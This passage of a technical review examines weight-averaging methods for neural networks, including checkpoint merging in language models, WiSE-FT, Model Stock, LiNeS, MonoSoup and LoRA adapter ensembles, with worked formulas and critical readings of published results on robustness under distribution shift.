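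Averaging along a run also helps when the training and test data come from the same distribution. When Arpit and colleagues mixed all the domains and split the images at random, the moving average raised accuracy from 94.4 to 96.8 percent on PACS and from 77.1 to 83.6 percent on Office-Home. Much of the benefit therefore comes from reducing noise in the weights, which is also the main reason developers of language models use it.

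### Checkpoint merging in language models

Language model developers save checkpoints at intervals of billions of tokens and can average them afterwards, which is called checkpoint merging. Many developers keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only at the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling on it. Lowering the rate lets them settle, but this takes more training, and the developer must decide in advance when to start. Checkpoint merging is mainly used to remove some of the same movement without further training, by averaging recent checkpoints.

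*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) measures the gain from merging checkpoints over a run of 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than unmerged ones, averaged over 12 benchmarks. The gap narrowed as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens, and the two scores were nearly the same by the end. The merged score at each point is the best of three averaging windows, which makes merging look slightly better than it would with one window fixed in advance. The developers still chose a merge, spanning 500 billion tokens, as their final base model.

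The German and English model Soofi S gives similar evidence from the end of training. Its developers lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, continued at that rate for 1.6 trillion tokens, then tried a last stage in which the rate fell to zero. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes 22 merges of checkpoints from all these stages, made with equal weights, weights that favoured later checkpoints, or blends of just two checkpoints. The best merge, an equal average of 13 checkpoints from the last stage, compares with the unmerged checkpoint as follows. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

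| Measure | Unmerged checkpoint | Best merge |
|---|---|---|
| German accuracy (%) | 80.10 | 80.34 |
| German bits per byte | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
| English accuracy (%) | 77.39 | 77.28 |
| English bits per byte | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |

German improved slightly and English got slightly worse, so the developers kept the unmerged checkpoint.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* is more positive, stating that merging six checkpoints consistently produced a stronger model than any of them alone, but its account of the merge gives no scores. The checkpoints were only 25 optimisation steps apart and together spanned about 8 billion of roughly 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Some of the difference from Soofi S may be due to the learning rate. A.X K2 ended pretraining at a tenth of its peak rate, which probably left more movement in the weights for averaging to remove.

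None of these comparisons measures robustness to distribution shift, as DomainBed and the ImageNet variants do. The figures for Nemotron 3 Super and Soofi S come from general benchmarks, even though the Soofi S team listed robustness among its reasons for merging. The A.X K2 developers also credit merging with better robustness, as does *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which averages the checkpoints with the best validation scores, but both offer this as a rationale without measuring it. The evidence that averaging checkpoints from one run improves accuracy under distribution shift comes from image classification.

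### Why more checkpoints of the same run add little

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that simple averages of checkpoints from one run worked better than TIES and DARE, two merging methods built for models with separately learned skills. The paper's explanation is that these checkpoints lie along one path, so their updates are strongly correlated, and each checkpoint contains all the changes that led to the one before it.

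Simple algebra makes the nesting visible. Let d₀ be the change from checkpoint θ₀ to θ₁, d₁ the change from θ₁ to θ₂, and so on. The equal average of four checkpoints is

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾ · d₀ + ½ · d₁ + ¼ · d₂

An average of checkpoints from one run contains only changes that the run had already made, with the later ones scaled down. Averaging therefore resembles lowering the learning rate during training, which also makes later changes smaller. An average of separate runs combines changes from all of them, which no single run contains.

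The resemblance is imperfect because, with smaller steps, the run would have passed through different weights, where the gradients would have led to different changes. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proves that saved checkpoints cannot fully make up for this. It constructs two smooth loss functions for which plain gradient descent with step size h produces exactly the same checkpoints. If the steps had shrunk along the way, the two runs would have ended at points separated by a distance proportional to h³. No calculation based on the checkpoints can find both endpoints, even if it also uses the gradient and loss at each one.

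Their merging method comes as close as this limit allows. In the example, it treats ¾, ½ and ¼ as the independent probabilities of making each change, and weights checkpoint θᵢ by the probability of making exactly i changes. The four checkpoints then get about 9, 41, 41 and 9 percent of the weight, while the plain average gives each 25 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on saved checkpoints of two language models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B, all from the phase with a constant learning rate. For each model, they compared three window lengths and three weighting schemes on 15 general tasks, making 270 comparisons in total. The merge beat the latest checkpoint in 219 comparisons, but beat the best checkpoint in the window in only 147. The best checkpoint is a demanding baseline because it is chosen separately for each task, after the results are known. The 270 comparisons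 are far from independent because they reuse the same two training runs and the same test questions.

Longer windows did not help much. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, SmolLM3 scored 43.7 percent when its last 10 checkpoints were merged and 43.3 percent when its last 15 were. For the larger model, doubling the window from 20 checkpoints to 40, which covered about 1.6 trillion tokens, raised the score only from 44.5 to 45.0 percent.

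Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Extra-Merge* that the loss halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints was lower than at either, as if the run were bouncing between the walls of a valley while moving slowly along its floor. Between two neighbouring merged checkpoints, each an average of eight, the loss fell steadily from the earlier to the later. Merging had removed the bouncing and left the slow progress. Averaging more checkpoints can cancel more of the sideways movement, but it cannot move the weights further along the valley than the run has gone.

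Their method extends the line through recent merged checkpoints past the newest one and stops when the validation loss no longer improves. This lowered the loss more than ordinary merging did in models from 124 million to 2 billion parameters, and it raised accuracy on general tasks for Pythia-12B. They did not test robustness.

Zhou and colleagues also report that five successive merged checkpoints lie almost on a straight line, with over 94 percent of their variation in one direction. They argue that smoothing does not by itself produce such a line, but over so short a stretch it does. Each merged checkpoint is an average of eight checkpoints and shares seven of them with the next, so the averages would line up even if the run had no direction. For purely random, independent steps in a space with very many dimensions, this overlap alone would put about 96 percent of the variation along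 one line. The fall in loss beyond the last average is better evidence that the direction is useful.

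## Can two fine-tuned models, or one, replace a whole soup?

Ordinary soups average fine-tuned networks and leave out the pretrained network those networks started from. Four methods include it, which takes no extra training and lets them work with only one or two fine-tuned networks, although the result is then not strictly a soup. With two fine-tuned networks, Model Stock came within about half a point of a 48-member greedy soup on ImageNet and matched it on ImageNet's variants. A single fine-tuned network can sometimes match a soup's robustness too, but usually with lower ImageNet accuracy.

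### Moving one network back towards its starting point

Wortsman and colleagues proposed the simplest method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), in 2021, a year before model soups. It fine-tunes a network once and then mixes its weights θ₁ with the pretrained weights θ₀:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁ = θ₀ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The right-hand form shows that this is the same as multiplying the fine-tuning update by α. A coefficient of 0 gives the pretrained network and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The pretrained network must already be able to do the task, as CLIP can with a final layer built from captions. These are the results for the large CLIP model ViT-L/14@336px:

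| Coefficient α | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

With a mixing coefficient between about 0.45 and 0.75, the mixture beat the fine-tuned network on ImageNet and the zero-shot network on the variants. At 0.5 it gained 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on the variants over ordinary fine-tuning. On six other distribution shifts, Wortsman and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.5 raised accuracy on the shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3.

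They attribute this to the two networks making different mistakes and being confident on different data. They measured confidence as the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, using networks in which only the final layer had changed. For such networks, mixing weights is identical to mixing outputs. The fine-tuned network was more confident on ImageNet, while the zero-shot network was more confident under distribution shift. When the two disagree, the more confident network tends to decide the result, and it is often the one better suited to the image.

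Recent work still finds large gains. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one collection of bird photographs retrieved the right result first for 71.6 percent of queries on a held-out collection. Halving the change that fine-tuning had made to its weights raised that to 82.3 percent, and accuracy on the original collection rose slightly, from 91.1 to 91.5 percent. These results come from one model trained with one seed.

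Other tests are less favourable. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.5 preserved general ability but lost some of the specialisation that fine-tuning was meant to provide. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of video search, compares interpolating an ordinary fine-tuned model with training on a purpose-built loss. At equal general accuracy, interpolation gave worse results on time-sensitive queries in nearly every comparison.

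Interpolation also depends on how well the pretrained network does the task. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed pull towards the pretrained weights adds bias when those weights are poor at the task, as on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs. They are discussing Mixout, which randomly swaps in pretrained weights during training. Wortsman and colleagues had gained 6.2 points on iWildCam by interpolating after training, although the zero-shot network scored below 30 percent there, so a weak pretrained network does not always rule out interpolation.

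### Choosing the coefficient without shifted data

The best coefficient depends on the test set. For two CLIP models, accuracy peaked at these values of α:

| Test set | ViT-L/14@336px | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.60–0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.35–0.40 | 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | 0.25–0.30 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.25–0.35 | 0.25–0.30 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.20–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |

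Test sets that differ more from ImageNet do best with more weight on the pretrained model. Choosing the coefficient using only ImageNet images therefore tends to give the fine-tuned model too much weight. On the variants, the coefficient that was best on ImageNet scored about two points below the best possible average for the larger model and about three points below for the smaller one. It still beat ordinary fine-tuning on the variants by almost seven points for both models.

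Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For both models, 0.5 came within half a point of the best average on the variants, closer than the value chosen using ImageNet. But they chose 0.5 by looking at results on shifted data, and they leave open how to find the best value for a particular shift.

Some developers avoid the problem by choosing the coefficient on the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), for example, tried ten coefficients for a fashion search model and chose one by its scores on the evaluation benchmarks. It argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that the scores are due to chance, but they still show what the method achieves when labelled data from the shifted distribution are available, as with the oracle rule in DomainBed.

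A substitute for the shifted data may be good enough for validation. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses images retrieved from open data as a validation set. A related test used each of four ImageNet variants in turn for validation, and each led to better checkpoints than fine-tuning without validation. The study used validation images only to choose checkpoints, but the same images could also be used to choose interpolation coefficients.

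### How Model Stock calculates the coefficient

Jang and colleagues use geometry instead of a search. They found that the weights of fine-tuned models that differ only in random seed lie on a thin shell around a common centre, and that averages closer to the centre are more accurate. Their method, Model Stock, uses two such models and the pretrained network to estimate the nearest point to that centre in each layer.

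Take the pretrained weights as the origin. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two updates, both of length l and separated by the angle φ. Let m be their average and μ the unknown centre. The shell has right angles at its centre, between any two runs and between any run and the pretrained network:

(τ₁ − μ) · (τ₂ − μ) = 0 and (0 − μ) · (τᵢ − μ) = 0

The coefficient follows in four steps:

1. The right-hand condition gives μ · τᵢ = ‖μ‖² for both runs, so μ · m = ‖μ‖² as well.
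2. With that, the left-hand condition gives ‖μ‖² = τ₁ · τ₂ = l² cos φ, which can be calculated without knowing where μ is.
3. The squared length of the average is ‖m‖² = ¼ · (l² + l² + 2l² cos φ) = ½ · l² (1 + cos φ).
4. The point t · m is closest to μ when the line between them is perpendicular to m, so (μ − t · m) · m = 0. This gives

t = (μ · m) / ‖m‖² = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

The two updates have equal lengths and make equal angles with μ, so no uneven mixture of them would come closer to μ. The merged layer is θ₀ + t · m.

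At 60 degrees, cos φ is 0.5 and t is 1/1.5, or two thirds. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the pretrained network and 0.36 and 0.48 in the two fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned average is 0.42, and Model Stock sets the weight two thirds of the way from 0.30 to 0.42, at 0.38. At 90 degrees, cos φ and t are both zero, so the layer returns to its pretrained weights. The method treats perpendicular updates entirely as noise because they have no shared component.

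For N runs the formula becomes

t = N cos φ / [1 + (N − 1) cos φ]

At 60 degrees, the Model Stock formula gives t = 2/3 for two runs, 3/4 for three and 10/11 for ten, so the pretrained network matters less as runs are added. For one run, the formula gives t = cos φ, which would be WiSE-FT with a calculated coefficient, but φ is the angle between runs, so Model Stock needs at least two.

### Is closeness to the centre the reason it works?

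Jang and colleagues applied the formula to finished runs and compared the results with plain averages, again using the average of 50 runs as the centre.

| Merged network | Distance from the centre | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 runs | 9.19 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Model Stock, 2 runs | 7.62 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Average of 3 runs | 7.44 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
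| Model Stock, 3 runs | 6.49 | 80.4 | 50.2 |
| Average of 50 runs | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |

On ImageNet, models closer to the centre score higher, as the theory predicts, but this does not hold on the variants. There, Model Stock with two runs was 2.2 points more accurate than the average of three, despite being further from the centre, and 1.5 points more accurate than the centre itself. Its robustness must therefore come partly from moving towards the pretrained weights, whether or not that brings it closer to the centre. With a third run, Model Stock moved less towards the pretrained weights, and its accuracy on the variants fell slightly.

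Jang and colleagues also explain WiSE-FT by closeness to the centre, since some points between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights are closer to the centre than the fine-tuned weights are. This may account for the small rise in accuracy on ImageNet, but by the same evidence it cannot account for most of the larger rise on the variants.

### Two runs against 48

Standard Model Stock merges the two networks after every pass over the data, and both continue training from the merged weights. In the main comparison, all runs trained for ten passes and started with a final layer built from captions.

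| Method | Runs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 1 | 78.35 | 47.03 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.89 | 50.99 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.76 | 52.08 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.42 | 50.83 |

Model Stock used a twenty-fourth of the runs and scored 0.5 points lower than the greedy soup on ImageNet, but 0.2 points higher on the variants. It scored slightly higher than the uniform soup on ImageNet and about one point lower on the variants.

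The result depended on the training recipe. With 16 passes and stronger image distortions, Model Stock reached 81.19 percent on ImageNet but only 48.69 percent on the variants, two points below the greedy soup from the original CLIP experiment. A greedy soup can combine models from a sweep of many recipes, but a Model Stock user has to choose one recipe in advance. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have selected the less robust of these two recipes.

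Model Stock beat ordinary fine-tuning with the same total amount of training. Two runs of eight passes, merged as they trained, scored 80.1 percent on ImageNet and 48.8 percent on the variants, against 79.7 and 46.7 percent for one run of 16 passes. On the larger ViT-L/14, Model Stock raised accuracy from 87.1 to 87.7 percent on ImageNet and from 68.0 to 73.5 percent on the variants. However, Jang and colleagues don't report results for a soup of that model.

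Independent tests show that Model Stock depends on the fine-tuning runs being similar. In Buades and Lisani's experiments, it clearly beat the equal average of the same two networks, but many of the 2,415 pairs from the released CLIP sweep merged badly. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested the method on publicly available versions of four language models, fine-tuned for a variety of purposes. The merged models stayed close to the base model in both weights and benchmark scores, as the formula should produce when updates have little in common. Hitit and colleagues call this a stress test outside the method's intended use.

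### Scaling early layers more than late ones

WiSE-FT multiplies the whole update by one number. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, scale it by depth instead. For layer ℓ of L, the coefficient is

λ(ℓ) = a + b · (ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

With a = b = 0.5, the first layer keeps half its update, the last keeps all of it, and the coefficients rise evenly in between. The reasoning is that early layers hold general features useful for many tasks, such as edges and textures, while late layers hold features specific to one task.

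To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks. On average, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the chosen task from 48.3 to 90.5 percent but lowered it on the other seven from 48.3 to 38.0 percent. Scaling restored accuracy on the other tasks to 48.0 percent and left accuracy on the chosen task at 90.3 percent. Scaling down the late layers instead greatly reduced accuracy on the chosen task. The researchers set each network's scaling strength by weighing both kinds of accuracy, so they needed data for the other tasks.

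LiNeS can also improve a finished soup. On the 70 released CLIP networks, it raised the uniform soup's ImageNet accuracy from 79.99 to 80.47 percent and the greedy soup's from 81.01 to 81.16 percent. Using a single coefficient for all layers gave 80.17 percent for the uniform soup and 81.01 percent for the greedy soup.

### MonoSoup, step by step

MonoSoup, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, scales different directions within each layer. It uses no data and needs only the pretrained weights and one fine-tuned network. For each weight matrix:

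1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update W.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple patterns, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each pattern is a direction of change, and its singular value σᵢ gives its strength. The strongest comes first.
3. Calculate the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter. With pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), it is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Round this to a whole number k. The first k directions form the strong part of the update and the rest form the weak part.
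4. Calculate two measures of how much the weak part matters. The first is ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which compares its strongest direction with the strongest of all. The second is s, the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole update.
5. Multiply the weak part by λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ) · s and the strong part by λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak. Add both to the pretrained weights.

Suppose a layer's update has the singular values 12, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 22. The effective rank is 3.9, so k is 4 and the weak part consists of the last two directions. Then ρ = (1/12)² = 0.007. The squared singular values sum to 170, and the weak part contributes 2 of that, so s = √(2/170) = 0.108. This gives λ_weak = 0.007 + 0.993 × 0.108 = 0.115 and λ_strong = 0.885.

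| Directions | Singular value before | Coefficient | Singular value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.885 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.885 | 3.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.885 | 1.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.1 |

The method keeps some of the weak part because removing it lowers accuracy. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deleted the weakest directions from CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the variants, even with 95 percent of the squared singular values left. On 20 smaller tasks, however, keeping 5 percent of the directions preserved almost all the accuracy.

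Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so MonoSoup shrinks the update in every direction and, like WiSE-FT, moves the network back towards its pretrained weights. A second version is closest to WiSE-FT. It replaces the effective rank with a fixed threshold, defining the strong part as the smallest set of directions that holds 80 percent of the squared singular values. The weak part then holds almost 20 percent, s is close to √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and both coefficients are near one half, which makes this version nearly the same as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5.

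The uneven scaling does seem to help. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied MonoSoup to all 70 networks, then interpolated between the resulting weights and the pretrained ones. The average curve was above the curves for WiSE-FT alone and LiNeS on every variant.

### Does one network match a soup?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report detailed results for four of the 70 networks. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the variants, in percent. For WiSE-FT, they chose the coefficient that did best on the variants.

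| Network | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | LiNeS | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.38 / 47.96 | 78.73 / 49.12 | 80.46 / 49.10 | 80.34 / 48.94 | 80.03 / 49.95 |
| Best on the variants | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.12 / 51.54 | 78.25 / 51.56 | 78.21 / 50.91 | 78.29 / 51.60 |
| Worst on ImageNet | 74.99 / 38.64 | 78.00 / 45.75 | 77.31 / 44.96 | 77.38 / 45.22 | 77.76 / 46.54 |
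| Worst on the variants | 76.53 / 36.71 | 77.11 / 45.2 | 78.13 / 41.33 | 78.03 / 42.78 | 78.55 / 44.21 |

The greedy soup of the same collection scored 81.0 percent on ImageNet and 50.7 percent on the variants. A practitioner without shifted data would start from the network that is best on ImageNet. Starting from that network, automatic MonoSoup scored 48.94 percent on the variants, closing about a third of the gap between the fine-tuned network and the soup, and was 0.7 points below the soup on ImageNet. The fixed-threshold version closed almost three quarters of the gap on the variants but lost more on ImageNet.

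The claim that MonoSoup surpasses the greedy soup is based on its results with the most robust of the 70 networks. That network already matched the soup on the variants before MonoSoup was applied, but identifying it required labelled images from those variants. With MonoSoup, it was almost three points behind the soup on ImageNet.

The two weakest networks gained the most, six to eight points. Much of this gain only restored ability that the starting network already had. The starting network scored 46.2 percent on the variants, more than automatic MonoSoup reached from either of the two weak networks.

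LiNeS is the closest alternative to MonoSoup. When applied to the network that was best on ImageNet, it beat automatic MonoSoup by less than 0.2 points on both measures. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues criticise LiNeS for having settings that require labelled data, but Wang and colleagues used a = b = 0.5 for all 70 networks and still improved average accuracy on both ImageNet and the variants. MonoSoup also has a setting, its threshold. The automatic version avoids it, but was 0.7 to 1.4 points less accurate on the variants than the version with a threshold for these four networks.

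The 70 networks all started with a final layer trained on ImageNet. Single networks did much better against soups when the final layer came from CLIP's captions:

| Method | Fine-tuned networks | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| LiNeS, a = b = 0.5 | 1 | 78.9 | 51.1 |
| LiNeS, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 | 1 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
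| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |

Here MonoSoup beat both soups on the variants, using a network that had not been chosen for its robustness. A second network gave almost the same scores. WiSE-FT, a far simpler method, did nearly as well. The starting network probably explains the difference from the other collection. It scored 48.5 percent on the variants with the caption-based layer and 46.2 percent with the trained one, so moving back towards the caption-based version restored more accuracy.

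Both methods were 0.8 to 1.6 points behind the soups on ImageNet. The comparison favours the single networks in one respect, because a soup can also be moved back towards the pretrained weights, and these soups were not.

MonoSoup takes only seconds to run on a CLIP model, so it is worth trying. But the published results come from its developers, two of whom also worked on LiNeS, and no independent test appears to have been published by early December 2026.

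### Small gains on a language model

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, three times on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They describe gains of 9.2 points on GSM-Plus and GSM8K-Platinum, two modified versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K. Those gains are measured from the base model, so they include the effect of fine-tuning. Averages over the three runs separate the two:

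| Test | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | With LiNeS (%) | With MonoSoup (%) | MonoSoup's gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 56.9 | 0.9 |
| GSM-Plus | 22.5 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 50.1 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 1.3 |
| SciQ | 92.6 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 33.7 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 1.3 |

MonoSoup itself added about one point, and it improved all three runs on all five tests. Merging two of the runs with Model Stock gave about the same scores on average. The comparison did not include a uniform or greedy soup, so these results cannot show whether one language model can replace a soup.

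These tests are all close to the training data in language and subject. A stronger test of distribution shift took Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned only on English mathematics and measured its accuracy on questions in eight languages. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 32.6 to 30.6 percent, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8 percent, slightly above the base model. The largest gain over the fine-tuned model was 7.2 points, in English, while the other seven languages gained 2.7 points on average. MonoSoup therefore did more than restore accuracy in languages that fine-tuning had damaged.

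## Can low-rank adapters make ensembles cheap?

MonoSoup and Model Stock save compute by using fewer fine-tuned networks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps all the ensemble members but cuts the storage and optimiser memory of each by a factor of a hundred or more. It saves much less computation, because every training run still passes its data through the full model. The few tests under distribution shift suggest that ensembles of LoRA adapters improve calibration more than accuracy.

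### What LoRA saves

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀, with n rows and d columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The update BA can change the matrix in at most r independent directions, and r is called the rank. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins at its pretrained weights.

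Full fine-tuning trains all nd numbers in the matrix, while LoRA trains only r(n + d). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. The usual optimiser, AdamW, stores two running averages for each trained number, so the memory they need shrinks by the same factor.

LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters, takes up 25 gigabytes, while a rank-8 adapter for it takes up 30 megabytes (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023, *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*). Five fully fine-tuned copies would need 125 gigabytes, but five adapters sharing one base model need little more than 25.

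LoRA reduces computation much less. Each training step runs the whole model forwards, then sends the error signal back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. LoRA avoids only computing the gradients of the frozen weights, which is roughly a third of the computation in an ordinary training step. Training k adapters therefore still takes k runs, each with more than half the computation of full fine-tuning.

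Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that an output ensemble of three adapters takes about three times the training time, peak memory and inference time of one adapter. Training the adapters one after another would avoid the extra peak memory, but not the extra time. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) likewise count N adapters as requiring N times the training and storage of one in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*.

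Even smaller members can be too weak. In the 2023 experiments on LLaMA-13b, an ensemble with only the final layer fine-tuned scored 52 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, while a LoRA ensemble scored 83 percent.

### Averaging the factors or the products

A LoRA soup can average either the factors A and B or their products BA, and the results differ for the same reason as in the earlier toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If one adapter has the factors (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1), their products average to 1, but their averaged factors multiply to 0.

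For any two adapters, the difference is

½ · (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − [½(B₁ + B₂)] · [½(A₁ + A₂)] = ¼ · (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The right side is small if the adapters have similar factors, as they may after short runs from the same starting A. It can be large if each run draws its own random A. Even two runs that arrive at the same update may have very different factors, because multiplying B by any invertible matrix M and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged: (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA. Networks with their neurons in a different order pose a similar problem.

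Averaging the products avoids the problem and gives the same weights as adding each adapter to the base model and averaging the resulting models. All members start from the same weights, even with different random values of A, because every product starts at zero.

The average of k products can have a rank of up to kr, so it generally does not fit into one adapter of rank r. It does fit exactly into a wider adapter, with the B matrices side by side and the A matrices stacked:

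(1/k) · (B₁A₁ + … + BₖAₖ) = (1/k) · [B₁ … Bₖ] · [A₁; …; Aₖ]

A practitioner can keep this wider adapter or add the average to the full matrix. The table compares both options with an output ensemble for eight rank-16 adapters on one 4096 by 4096 matrix.

| Way to combine the adapters | Numbers stored beside the base matrix | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|
| Output ensemble | 1.05 million | Eight passes through the model |
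| One concatenated adapter of rank 128 | 1.05 million | One pass, with 6% more multiplications for this matrix |
| Merged into the full matrix | None, or 16.8 million if the original base must also remain available | One pass, with nothing added |

Merging suits a model with a single use, but concatenation is better when many adapted versions share one base model, because each version remains a small file. At 128 adapters, the concatenated adapter has as many parameters as the full matrix, so it no longer saves space.

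### One large adapter or several small ones

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, compared these options on Llama-3-8B, training and testing on eight commonsense reasoning tasks. They used both ordinary training and variational gradient descent (VGD), which splits an adapter into rank-1 pieces and lets the pieces influence one another's updates.

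| Model | Adapters trained | Passes per input | Ordinary training (%) | VGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter of rank 32 | 1 | 1 | 84.97 | 85.48 |
| One adapter of rank 256 | 1 | 1 | 82.75 | 83.54 |
| Average of eight rank-32 adapters | 8 | 1 | 87.00 | 87.31 |
| Output ensemble of eight rank-32 adapters, trained jointly | 8 | 8 | – | 89.33 |

With ordinary training, the average of eight adapters beat a single adapter of the same total rank by more than four points. But that larger adapter did worse than a single rank-32 adapter, so its rank or training settings probably suited the task badly. The average's 2.0-point gain over the rank-32 adapter is a fairer measure of what averaging adds. Averaging improved results on all eight tasks, but it took eight training runs instead of one.

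The joint output ensemble scored a further two points above the merged average but used eight times the compute at inference. More than half of that lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the ensemble scored 85.3 percent and the merged average 76.4. On the other seven tasks, the lead averaged about one point. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to joint training, but the ensemble also combined outputs instead of weights. Testing an output ensemble of the eight independently trained adapters would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues also describe the joint ensemble as using eight times the training of the merged average, although that average needs eight trained adapters too.

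Similarly, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* that an ensemble of small adapters had a lower generalisation error (the gap between performance on training and test data) than one adapter of the same total size.

Their larger gains came when they trained adapters for ten language tasks and combined the adapters' outputs with learned weights. On Llama-3-8B, this ensemble was 10.8 percent more accurate than one adapter trained on all ten tasks, but used four times the memory. Much of the gain probably came from keeping conflicting tasks apart. In 27 of 45 task pairs, training LoRA on both tasks together gave worse results than training it on one alone, compared with 20 of 45 for full fine-tuning. Sharing adapters among similar tasks kept most of the benefit with only 9 percent more computation than a single adapter.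 The members of an ordinary soup are all trained on the same task, so there is no such conflict to remove.

### Does low rank limit diversity or protect locality?

Low rank could harm a soup by giving its members too few ways to differ, or help it by keeping them close enough for their average to behave like an ensemble.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that LoRA training keeps adapters close to their starting point. In Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training moved the adapter by only 0.12 to 0.16 percent of the length of the full pretrained weights, partly because an adapter contains so few numbers. In a more direct test, a linear approximation around the adapter's starting point matched the model's outputs with less than 1 percent error for LoRA on models with up to 34 billion parameters. If outputs are nearly linear in the adapter's numbers, adapters that share a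 starting point can be averaged with little loss. The test is weaker evidence for averaging adapters with different random values of A, because each has its own starting point.

Different starting values may also make the updates look more diverse than they are. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/64. If A changes little during training, updates from different starts will be almost perpendicular, whatever the members have learned. The average of eight such updates of equal length is about 35 percent as long as one of them, so averaging partly moves the weights back towards the pretrained model. Model Stock would treat these updates as noise and return almost to the pretrained weights.

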